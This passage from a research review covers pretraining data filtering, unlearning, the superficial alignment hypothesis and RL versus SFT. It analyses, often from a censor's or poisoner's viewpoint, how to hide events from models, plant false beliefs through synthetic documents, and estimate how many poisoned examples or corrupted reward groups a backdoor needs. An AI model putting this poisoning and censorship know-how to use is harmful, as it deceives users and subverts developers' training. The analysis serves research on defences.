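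The 305 million tokens are 0.06% of the models' pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more, and they expect the main obstacle to be finding good text. The WMDP datasets and questions, for example, cost more than $200,000 to produce. This obstacle would mostly disappear for a politically censored event, because books and foreign newspapers usually contain accounts of it. People restoring a model's knowledge of the event could also train on text that states the missing facts directly, whereas the scientific text may not have contained the answers to the test questions. They might therefore need far fewer than 305 million tokens.

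Filtering did not stop the models from using the knowledge when it was in the prompt. The team wrote another 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. A chatbot that searches the web could also read about a missing event and summarize it, so a censor would also have to control the search results or train the model not to use what it reads. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering from the abstract, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team fine-tuned the model and also showed it the abstract.

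A censor might prefer to teach a model a false account of a subject rather than leave a gap. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents on the subject to include errors, then adding the rewritten documents to midtraining. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time did not produce a coherent false belief. The declarations that Hu and colleagues planted all made the same claim in many styles. A censor with a single official version of events would be closer to that case.

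### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a long article may contain only a few sentences on the forbidden subject. Even those few sentences can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase, yet users could get basic French out of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this example to explain why they filter individual tokens.

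One experiment, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, tested whether filtering the training data could remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier identified medical tokens from the text on both sides of each one, since a word like "virus" can also refer to software. One variant, called loss masking, kept these tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

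Rathi and Radford measured the damage by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. An unfiltered model could match their largest model trained with placeholders using about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the one trained with document filtering using about one thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

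The models trained with token filtering often answered the team's open-ended questions about health with nonsense, such as describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Other answers were coherent but false, which may suit a censor if the user believes them. An absurd answer, however, would draw attention to the gap in the model's knowledge.

A censor could use the same technique to keep a long history of a city and delete only the sentences about a massacre there. No whole document would be missing, so the deletion would be less conspicuous. The censor would first need a model that could already recognize text about the subject. To build their classifier, Rathi and Radford identified 600 internal features that responded to medical text in an existing model with 9 billion parameters. They used these features to label training examples for a much smaller model.

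### Alternatives to deletion

Some methods train the model on the forbidden documents instead of removing them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that they can later switch off. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is a form of knowledge localization.

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer (between 1.5% and 3% of its components in one experiment). Text labelled as belonging to the subject to be removed changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

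The benefit over deletion comes from the documents the labeller misses. Once the labelled text has established the subject in the reserved part, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes the same weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, the labeller missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the amount missed. With simple filtering, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these is tiny by current standards.

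In a second experiment, the team removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For a given level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than filtering did, but training took about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance. SGTM also produces two models from one training run, one with biology and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete version to trusted users such as medical researchers. A censor could also sell the complete version abroad and release the restricted one at home.

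*DETER* combines deletion with active suppression. The researchers removed the documents that were most medical, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens, and kept some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on these examples, making their text less probable. At 1 billion parameters, this hardly affected the model's predictions on general text, though it harmed the model's biology knowledge somewhat more than filtering alone did. Suppression requires access to the removed documents, which a developer has, but a state that clears a subject from the web before anyone collects the data gets only the effect of deletion.

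### How quickly the subject returns

All three projects compared their methods with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common way to remove knowledge from a finished model. RMU fine-tunes the model so that its activations on the unwanted subject move towards a random pattern, while its activations on other text stay the same. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the missing subject until it predicted text about it as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, as a multiple of the number needed after document filtering in the same study.

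| Study | Model size | RMU | Document filtering | Token removal | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 0.15 | 1 | not tested | SGTM 1.1 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 0.67 | 1 | 8.7 | Loss masking 2 |
| *DETER* | 1 billion | 1.5, on a filtered model | 1 | 2.2 | Suppression 20 |

Filtering beats RMU in both studies that compare them directly. *DETER* applied RMU to a model that had already been filtered, so the 1.5 is the combined effect of filtering and RMU. The value of token removal is uncertain, since it was almost nine times as effective as document filtering in one study and about twice as effective in another that also removed medical content.

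In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning to restore, relative to the size of their pretraining, whichever removal method was used. The decline was steepest for RMU, an unlearning method, so filtering became increasingly robust compared with unlearning as models grew, as Rathi and Radford report. *DETER* shows a similar trend for document filtering, with the fine-tuning needed falling from 130,000 tokens for the smallest model to 100,000 for the largest. Only suppression became much stronger with size, rising from 390,000 to 2.09 million tokens, which is still just 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

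The absolute token counts in these studies are hard to reconcile. Restoring a filtered model took 100,000 tokens in *DETER* and 85 million in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, while O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million and still describe their models as resistant. But 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to teach medicine. The models in *DETER* had trained on educational web pages, and the test measured how well they predicted articles from PubMed, a database of medical papers. A little fine-tuning on PubMed probably taught them how such articles are written, which improves the predictions without adding much medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues pretrained, fine-tuned and tested on Wikipedia, so their models had no new style to learn. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models by asking them questions, which is closer to what a user of a censored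 model would do. Prediction error therefore seems to exaggerate how fast knowledge recovers, and the ratios within each study are more reliable than the token counts.

### Adding a few documents and removing nearly all of them

A poisoner can plant a gibberish backdoor with about 250 documents, even in a large corpus. A censor has to find nearly every document that carries the fact, and a larger corpus contains more of them. If N documents cover an event and a model needs m of them to learn about it, the filter has to catch a share of more than

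1 − m/N

If one in 100,000 documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus covered the event, N would be about 38,700. A filter that caught 98% of these documents would leave about 770, roughly three times the 250 that the backdoor needs. To leave fewer than 250, the filter would have to catch about 99.4%, and to leave fewer than ten, about 99.97%. If the corpus doubled while m stayed the same, the share that the filter could miss would halve.

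The value of m is the least certain part of this calculation, because none of these experiments counted how many documents it takes to teach a model one fact. The figure of 250 comes from a different task, which used purpose-made documents that all repeat the same pattern. The documents that a filter misses are also not a random sample. They probably include many that mention the event only briefly or indirectly, so 770 of them may teach the model less than 770 full accounts would.

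Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents about its target subject, although only 44% of the documents it flags are about that subject. Rathi and Radford studied the effect of classifier mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. When the classifier was otherwise accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by deleting more text, although the model also loses some other knowledge.

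A censor with a narrow target would lose much less data. With the same 44% accuracy, a filter that caught 98% of the 38,700 documents would delete about 86,000, or 0.002% of Olmo 3's corpus. Even if only one in a hundred deleted documents concerned the event, the loss would be 0.1%. The defenders had to remove far more because weapons-related biology overlaps with a large field that they wanted to keep. A censor can therefore delete everything that looks remotely relevant. The difficulty is finding relevant documents that don't look relevant, including those in other languages, which a list of English key terms would miss.

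In the position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues argue that developers should set hard limits on what a model can do, separately from teaching it good values. They distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, and note that filtering removes a capability only if it finds almost every relevant document. They add that even then, a capable model might reconstruct the knowledge from harmless pieces. For a censored event, those pieces could be a law passed the following month or a group of officials who all lost their posts in the same week. The model might infer that something had happened, but it is very unlikely to infer the names of the dead.

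If the filter misses too much, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Siddiqui and colleagues write that some methods that act on the model's weights can work even if the list of documents is incomplete, and the Spanish experiment with SGTM is an example.

They also answer the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to cut out cleanly. They argue that making the knowledge harder to recover is worthwhile in itself, since most adversaries have limited resources. This reasoning favours a censor even more than a defender, who fails if one determined person recovers the dangerous knowledge, because a censor mostly succeeds if millions of ordinary users ask a simple question and learn nothing.

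### Whether a model must know what it should avoid

Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering makes a model harder to control, because a model that has never seen bad material cannot recognize it. Maini and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument. O'Brien and colleagues report that both teams filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of pretraining and then gave their models safety training, and that the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than unfiltered ones. The experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which stories of badly behaved AI led to a better-behaved assistant, also supports this argument.

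O'Brien and colleagues reply that the objection applies to tendencies and not to precise knowledge. A model needs no special facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, so it can do both without having seen examples. A laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model that has not seen them cannot easily make it up. This would explain why filtering worked for biology and not for toxicity, but it is still a hypothesis, and the results it fits come from different models. The team tested some of the models from Maini and colleagues and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the others.

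Rathi and Radford tested the objection more directly by training their models to refuse questions about health and answer all others. The model with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so the objection held only for document filtering.

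They attribute the success to the task being simple. A model that has never trained on medical tokens only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, while recognizing toxicity requires noticing that familiar words have a harmful sense. If they are right, filtered models should also be poor at telling one missing subject from another. The team tested this with neurology and infectious disease, and the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at separating them.

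Omission and induced refusal can therefore work well together for a censor. Omission removes the knowledge, and a polite refusal replaces the nonsense that a filtered model would otherwise produce. Someone who later removes the refusal recovers little of the missing knowledge. However, the combination would work poorly if the censor wanted the model to refuse to discuss one event but give an official account of another, since the model would have trouble telling the two apart. The model might also miss allusions, because people often refer to a banned event by a date or an innocent phrase, and a model that never learned the connection would treat the phrase as ordinary text. It could not reveal anything about the event, but it would not refuse to discuss it either.

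### Missing facts and missing viewpoints

If a model lacks a fact, people can put it in the prompt or train the model on documents that state it. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. They conclude that a developer could add the missing text later without retraining from scratch, though this would still be expensive for an outsider. The result may not be quite the same, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model learns less from text added after pretraining than from the same text during it.

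A missing viewpoint is harder to restore, because no single statement contains it. If a corpus kept every date and figure about a strike but lost the strikers' accounts, a model trained on it would answer factual questions correctly but describe the strike as the employers saw it. The tests in these experiments would not detect the difference, because they use questions with one right answer or measure how well the model predicts text on a subject. The filters would also be hard to adapt, because they select text by subject, and a censor removing one side of a dispute would need a classifier that recognizes a point of view.

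No experiment has removed a viewpoint in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained a base model without most discussion of AI and found that it made fewer bad choices. Removing text therefore changed what the model tended to do as well as what it knew, but the team removed a whole subject rather than one side of it.

Removing one subject can also weaken a model on related subjects. When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles from the Wikipedia training data, the model became slightly worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Teaching such a model a list of biological facts would not necessarily repair this, because the missing articles would also have helped it learn about other fields.

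Restoring breadth would probably take many varied documents in roughly their original proportions, and the people doing it would have to know those proportions. In *DETER*, the researchers could compare each filtered model with one trained on the complete corpus. A user of a censored model has no such reference model unless the developer trains and releases one.

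## Comparisons that ask whether post-training can add capabilities

Several of the attacks described so far relied on what a model had already learned. Training on ninety personal details could bring out Hitler's persona because the model had learned about him in pretraining, and a handful of example refusals could make a chat model refuse to discuss a narrow topic because it had already learned to refuse. If post-training can only select among abilities that came from pretraining, an attacker who alters the post-training data can only bring out existing abilities. A censor who filters the pretraining corpus would also have less reason to worry that later training might restore what the filter removed.

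### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its usual wording in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), most of them from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles. On 300 test prompts, annotators rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%.

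Even smaller additions had visible effects. Thirteen of the examples were refusals of harmful requests, and the finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Adding 30 sample dialogues greatly improved its multi-turn conversation.

A thousand examples cannot have taught the model about all the subjects it could discuss afterwards, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining. But the experiment doesn't show that a larger or different dataset would add nothing. A small dataset should be enough to make a good assistant if the hypothesis is true, but it might also be enough if the hypothesis is false. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the similar objection that such studies show superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but don't show how much of alignment is superficial.

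Other critics looked at tasks where a thousand examples are not enough. As *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports, Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert argue that a model which already had an ability should reach its best performance quickly, whereas many tasks need a lot of fine-tuning before performance levels off. The paper blames the dispute on undefined words such as "capabilities" and proposes a measurement instead. For a task T, a target performance δ and a model with weights θ, it defines the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

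C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain training examples, an adapter or a prompt, so the measure puts all the usual ways of adapting a model on one scale. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. For some of the tasks in the experiments, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results. That is about the size of a 25,000-word text file. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been through pretraining took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. By this measure, the hypothesis looks right about good performance and doubtful about the best. (The lengths are only upper bounds, because nobody can compute the shortest program.)

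Refuting the hypothesis outright would require a post-trained model that does something no amount of prompting or sampling could get from its base model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to that set. Taken literally, this definition almost rules out expansion because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a language model gives every token, and therefore every correct answer, some probability. Experimenters have to use a fixed number of attempts, so whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how many they allow.

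### Teaching new facts

Facts are the easier case, because a model that has never read a fact usually cannot work it out. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, learned facts it lacked. They asked the model short questions about people, places and works, ten times each with different example questions in the prompt. Each time they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions.

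They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions about other facts usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned the whole dataset, but its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen, so it had become worse at using what it already knew.

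A simple equation fits the test accuracy, in percent, quite closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. Training on only unknown facts did more damage than the equation predicts. After 50 passes, accuracy was 25.8%, and the model could answer only 56% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 96% at the earlier stopping point.

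One possible mechanism is that the model gives newly learned answers to the wrong questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which such answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it. But their model eventually learned every new fact, so the results show that teaching facts this way is slow and harmful but possible. Each fact also appeared in the fine-tuning data as a single question with a single answer, whereas a pretraining corpus usually mentions a fact many times, in different words and alongside related facts.

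Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this variety. A language model writes many documents consistent with a chosen claim, and the developer trains a finished model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models adopt such claims by checking whether a model applied the claim to related questions, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it maintained the claim when challenged. They also compared the model's internal representation of the claim with its representations of facts it had learned normally. Training on the documents often produced something that behaved like a genuine belief, although very implausible claims were harder to implant. Stating the claim in the prompt or editing the weights directly did not produce this effect.

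It is hard to say exactly what such tests measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, treats measurement as the core problem in this research. A language model has a collection of belief-like tendencies, and a planted claim may affect only some of them.

Training on synthetic documents happens after pretraining but uses text that resembles pretraining data, so whether it refutes the hypothesis depends on what "alignment" includes. This definition matters less to an attacker than being able to add a belief to a finished model by training it on varied text, similar to the declarations that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data.

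### Crossing curves

Reasoning is harder to trace to one phase of training, because a base model may already solve a problem once in several hundred attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RL-trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks with tens or hundreds of samples. Results were similar for code and for problems with images. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9% at 128 samples.

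A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of samples and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A in 90% of samples but never solves B.

| Samples per problem | Average for the base model | Average for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

A user who asks once is much better off with the trained model. But the trained model has not learned to do anything the base model could not, and it no longer solves problem B. This is the pattern one would expect if RL only elicited existing abilities. If RL had taught new ways to solve problems, the trained model should have stayed ahead however many samples the experimenters drew.

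Yue and colleagues also tracked one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 declined. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's written solutions, but the team checked this on only two problems.

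These comparisons are complicated by the fact that a model can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports much worse results for other models. Of 239 correct answers checked, 96.7% rested on faulty reasoning, and the problem affected both the base model and its trained variants. The results on code are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

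One reply to Yue and colleagues was that the RL had been too short. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes the company's earlier method, ProRL, as showing that many more training steps could expand what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models with 1.5 billion parameters, drawing between 1,024 and 16,384 samples for each question. The newer model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting model did solve. Both solved 2,388. Three of the eight authors on Wu's paper are affiliated with NVIDIA, so this was not an outside test, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses.

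Some of these gains and losses must be chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts will solve it in one test and not in another. But chance alone would probably not produce almost four times as many losses as gains. This much sampling also makes some mathematics benchmarks nearly useless. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 samples and the older ProRL model solved 83.3%, but 8,192 random guesses would solve almost all of them. The puzzles are more informative. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-sample accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 samples. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of samples shown.

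*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing in the newer Qwen3-14B and concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. These pass@64 figures match 20/30 and 19/30, so if the benchmark had 30 problems, the decline was a single problem.

### Sampled answers and supplied answers

RL on checkable tasks learns from answers that the model itself samples, while SFT learns from answers that someone else supplies. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p = σ(z), where z is a number that training can raise or lower and σ is the same function as in preference training. SFT maximizes log p. RL maximizes the expected reward, which is just p if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The two slopes are

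SFT: d(log p)/dz = 1 − p

RL: dp/dz = p(1 − p)

On average, then, RL pushes towards the right answer p times as hard as SFT does, and SFT pushes hardest when that answer is improbable. When the model is right half the time, RL's push is half as strong as SFT's. When it is right once in a million attempts, RL's push is a millionth as strong, and in practice the model gets no push until it happens to sample a right answer.

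This would explain why Yue and colleagues got a different result from distillation, which is SFT on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Their distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of samples. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset separately with SFT and with the RL algorithm DAPO. SFT kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher than the SFT model with one sample (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%).

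Post-training can therefore expand what a model can solve, at least by the measure on which RL fails to do so. Only a weaker version of the hypothesis can still hold, because the new material came from outside the model.

How rare an answer can be before RL fails to find it depends on the amount of training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this with very small models, most of them with 10.7 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on text puzzles. In the puzzles, a familiar tool such as a key usually removes an obstacle. Occasionally it has stopped working for good, and after a few failures the player should switch to another tool. The team controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch. They then used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them.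 A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins, so the expected number of useful groups is

G = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

where N is the number of attempts per group, pᵢ is the chance that one attempt on the problem of group i switches and wins, and the sum runs over all groups in the training run. The team could calculate G from the base model before RL began. When G was about 35, half of the runs learned to switch. The share was about one in ten when G was 10 and nine in ten when it was 80.

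When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer in the pretraining games, none of 90 runs learned it. RL made the switch rarer because it kept rewarding the familiar tool. But with four to eight times as much RL, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 frequency. An experimenter who used only the smaller amount of RL would have concluded that RL could not teach it.

RL can also improve a model on problems where it never samples the right action. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, but its probability of switching tools for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of switching through training on the other rules. The model has to succeed at a skill on some problems during training, but the skill can then carry over to problems on which it never succeeded.

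### New combinations of old skills

The best evidence that RL can teach something new centers on this kind of skill transfer. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model invented functions that transform strings of characters. They then used RL on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not seen together, and could handle chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them.

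In this experiment, next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects, so training on supplied answers did worse than training on sampled ones. One possible explanation is that a model can memorize the answers in a dataset without learning to apply two functions in order, whereas RL reinforces whatever reasoning led the model to a right answer. Whatever the reason, the result means that SFT is not always the better way to add an ability.

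Yuan and colleagues also criticize the evidence from pass@k. If a base model already solves most of a benchmark when given enough attempts, RL has little left to add, and the curves will meet whether or not RL can teach new skills. The ProRL comparison supports this to some extent. Outside mathematics, the starting model had left many more questions unsolved, and 39 of the 48 questions gained were there.

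Researchers still disagree about how much composition a model needs to have seen before RL. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on algebra problems and then used RL on chains of three to five of them. RL helped a great deal when the earlier SFT data included some two-part chains, but without those it did not help at all, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Their model may have been able to combine functions occasionally before RL began, which would be enough to produce a first reward. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tested mathematical skills, RL on two separate skills rarely led to success on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice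 on combined tasks improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so that lucky guesses would not count.

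On problems of the same length as those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. RL on slightly longer problems, which had 11 to 14 operations and which the base model sometimes solved, did raise pass@128 on problems of that length. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. RL on problems that were far too hard did not produce this benefit. These results suggest that RL adds ability when it trains on tasks just beyond what pretraining covered, and makes the model more reliable elsewhere.

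In another experiment, the word problems in pretraining mostly used one kind of story, and RL included a second kind. When 0.1% or less of the pretraining examples used the second kind, RL could not transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, the transfer worked well, even on the longest problems.

Success on longer problems can look like elicitation or a new ability, depending on whether one measures single steps or the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task once in ten billion attempts on average, so no realistic number of samples would reveal the ability. If RL on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the full task 60% of the time. RL only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but users can now rely on it for a task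 that was practically impossible before.

AI agents carry out many such steps in a row, which may be why results on agents look more favourable to RL. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and reports that it did better in two attempts than its base model in sixteen, which the paper presents as evidence of new capability. But sixteen attempts is a low limit, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

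### The amount of post-training

The hypothesis dates from a time when post-training could be very small. *LIMA* used 750,000 tokens, while the post-training of the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, or 60,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the growth because Zhou and colleagues kept their dataset small on purpose. Still, results from *LIMA*'s thousand examples are weak evidence of what post-training on 45 billion tokens can do.

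More RL training gives the model more chances to find a rare success, as in the puzzle experiments, and lets the developer move on to harder tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves in several, then testing the model again as it improves. A task the model had no chance of solving at the start can become trainable halfway through. Yuan and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human through RL alone, with no human games to imitate. So RL in general is not limited to selecting among existing abilities. But a language model has far more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, and it needs some initial competence before it earns any reward.

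NVIDIA reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps and that performance sometimes declined. The company now proposes sampling more answers for each problem. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, larger groups of answers per problem worked less well when the total number of attempts was fixed, because there were fewer groups and a second success in the same group adds little. This suggests that larger groups will help only if the developer also increases the total number of attempts.

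None of these studies tests the largest commercial models, and the developers of those models generally do not say how much computing power each phase of training takes. The experiments that control the pretraining data use tiny models and artificial tasks. They can show that RL is able to add an ability under certain conditions, but not how often commercial training meets those conditions.

### What a small poisoned dataset can add

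A poisoned post-training set is usually closer in size to *LIMA*'s dataset than to Olmo 3's, so the superficial alignment hypothesis roughly describes an attacker's situation. A hundred examples of the average length in *LIMA* come to about 75,000 tokens. That is enough to bring out a refusal, a persona, compliance with harmful requests or a switch to a language the model can already use, but not to teach a language or a branch of science. A few poisoned examples will therefore not restore a subject that a developer has filtered out of pretraining.

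This restriction becomes weaker as base models improve. If a coding assistant was pretrained on thousands of vulnerability reports, an attacker who wants it to insert security flaws does not have to teach it what a flaw looks like. The poisoned examples only need to connect a trigger to an existing skill. Filtering such reports out of the corpus would also make the assistant worse at finding flaws, so developers have a good reason to keep them.

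Single facts fall in between. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that a model will not learn most facts that appear only once in its fine-tuning set if the developer stops training when accuracy on other questions peaks. Planting many new facts would also lower that accuracy, which the developer might notice. But an attacker would more likely use all the poisoned examples to state one claim in many different ways, as with synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues showed that such text can produce fairly deep beliefs, though it is unclear how few documents would be enough in a normal post-training set. A short exact string, such as the web address in the command-line backdoor, should be easier to plant because SFT supplies every token.

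An attacker who can corrupt only the rewards in RL has to wait for the model to show the bad behaviour, and the formula for useful groups gives a rough idea of how long the attack would take. Suppose that RL samples 16 answers to each prompt and that the attacker also needs 35 useful groups.

| How often the model already shows the behaviour | Share of groups with at least one case | Poisoned groups needed |
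|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of answers | 1.6% | about 2,200 |
| 1% of answers | 14.9% | about 236 |
| 20% of answers | 97.2% | about 36 |

The figure of 35 comes from puzzle models and changes with the training method, so the last column is only an illustration. The differences between its rows are more reliable. Poisoned SFT data that raised the behaviour from 0.1% to 20% of answers would cut the number of poisoned groups needed by a factor of about 60. This fits the PPO experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, in which a corrupted reward model worked only after poisoned SFT. Repeated passes also help the attacker, since showing a problem again creates a new group and another chance of success, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found.

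The same calculation applies to an attacker who plants an invented persona in the pretraining corpus and later tries to elicit it. With SFT, the attacker can supply answers in the persona's style. With RL alone, the attacker must have planted enough documents for the persona to appear in some answers unprompted. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, RL could build on word problems only if they made up more than 0.1% of the pretraining examples, and 0.1% is already as much poison as most of the pretraining attacks used. A persona might need a smaller share than a reasoning skill, but nobody has measured this.

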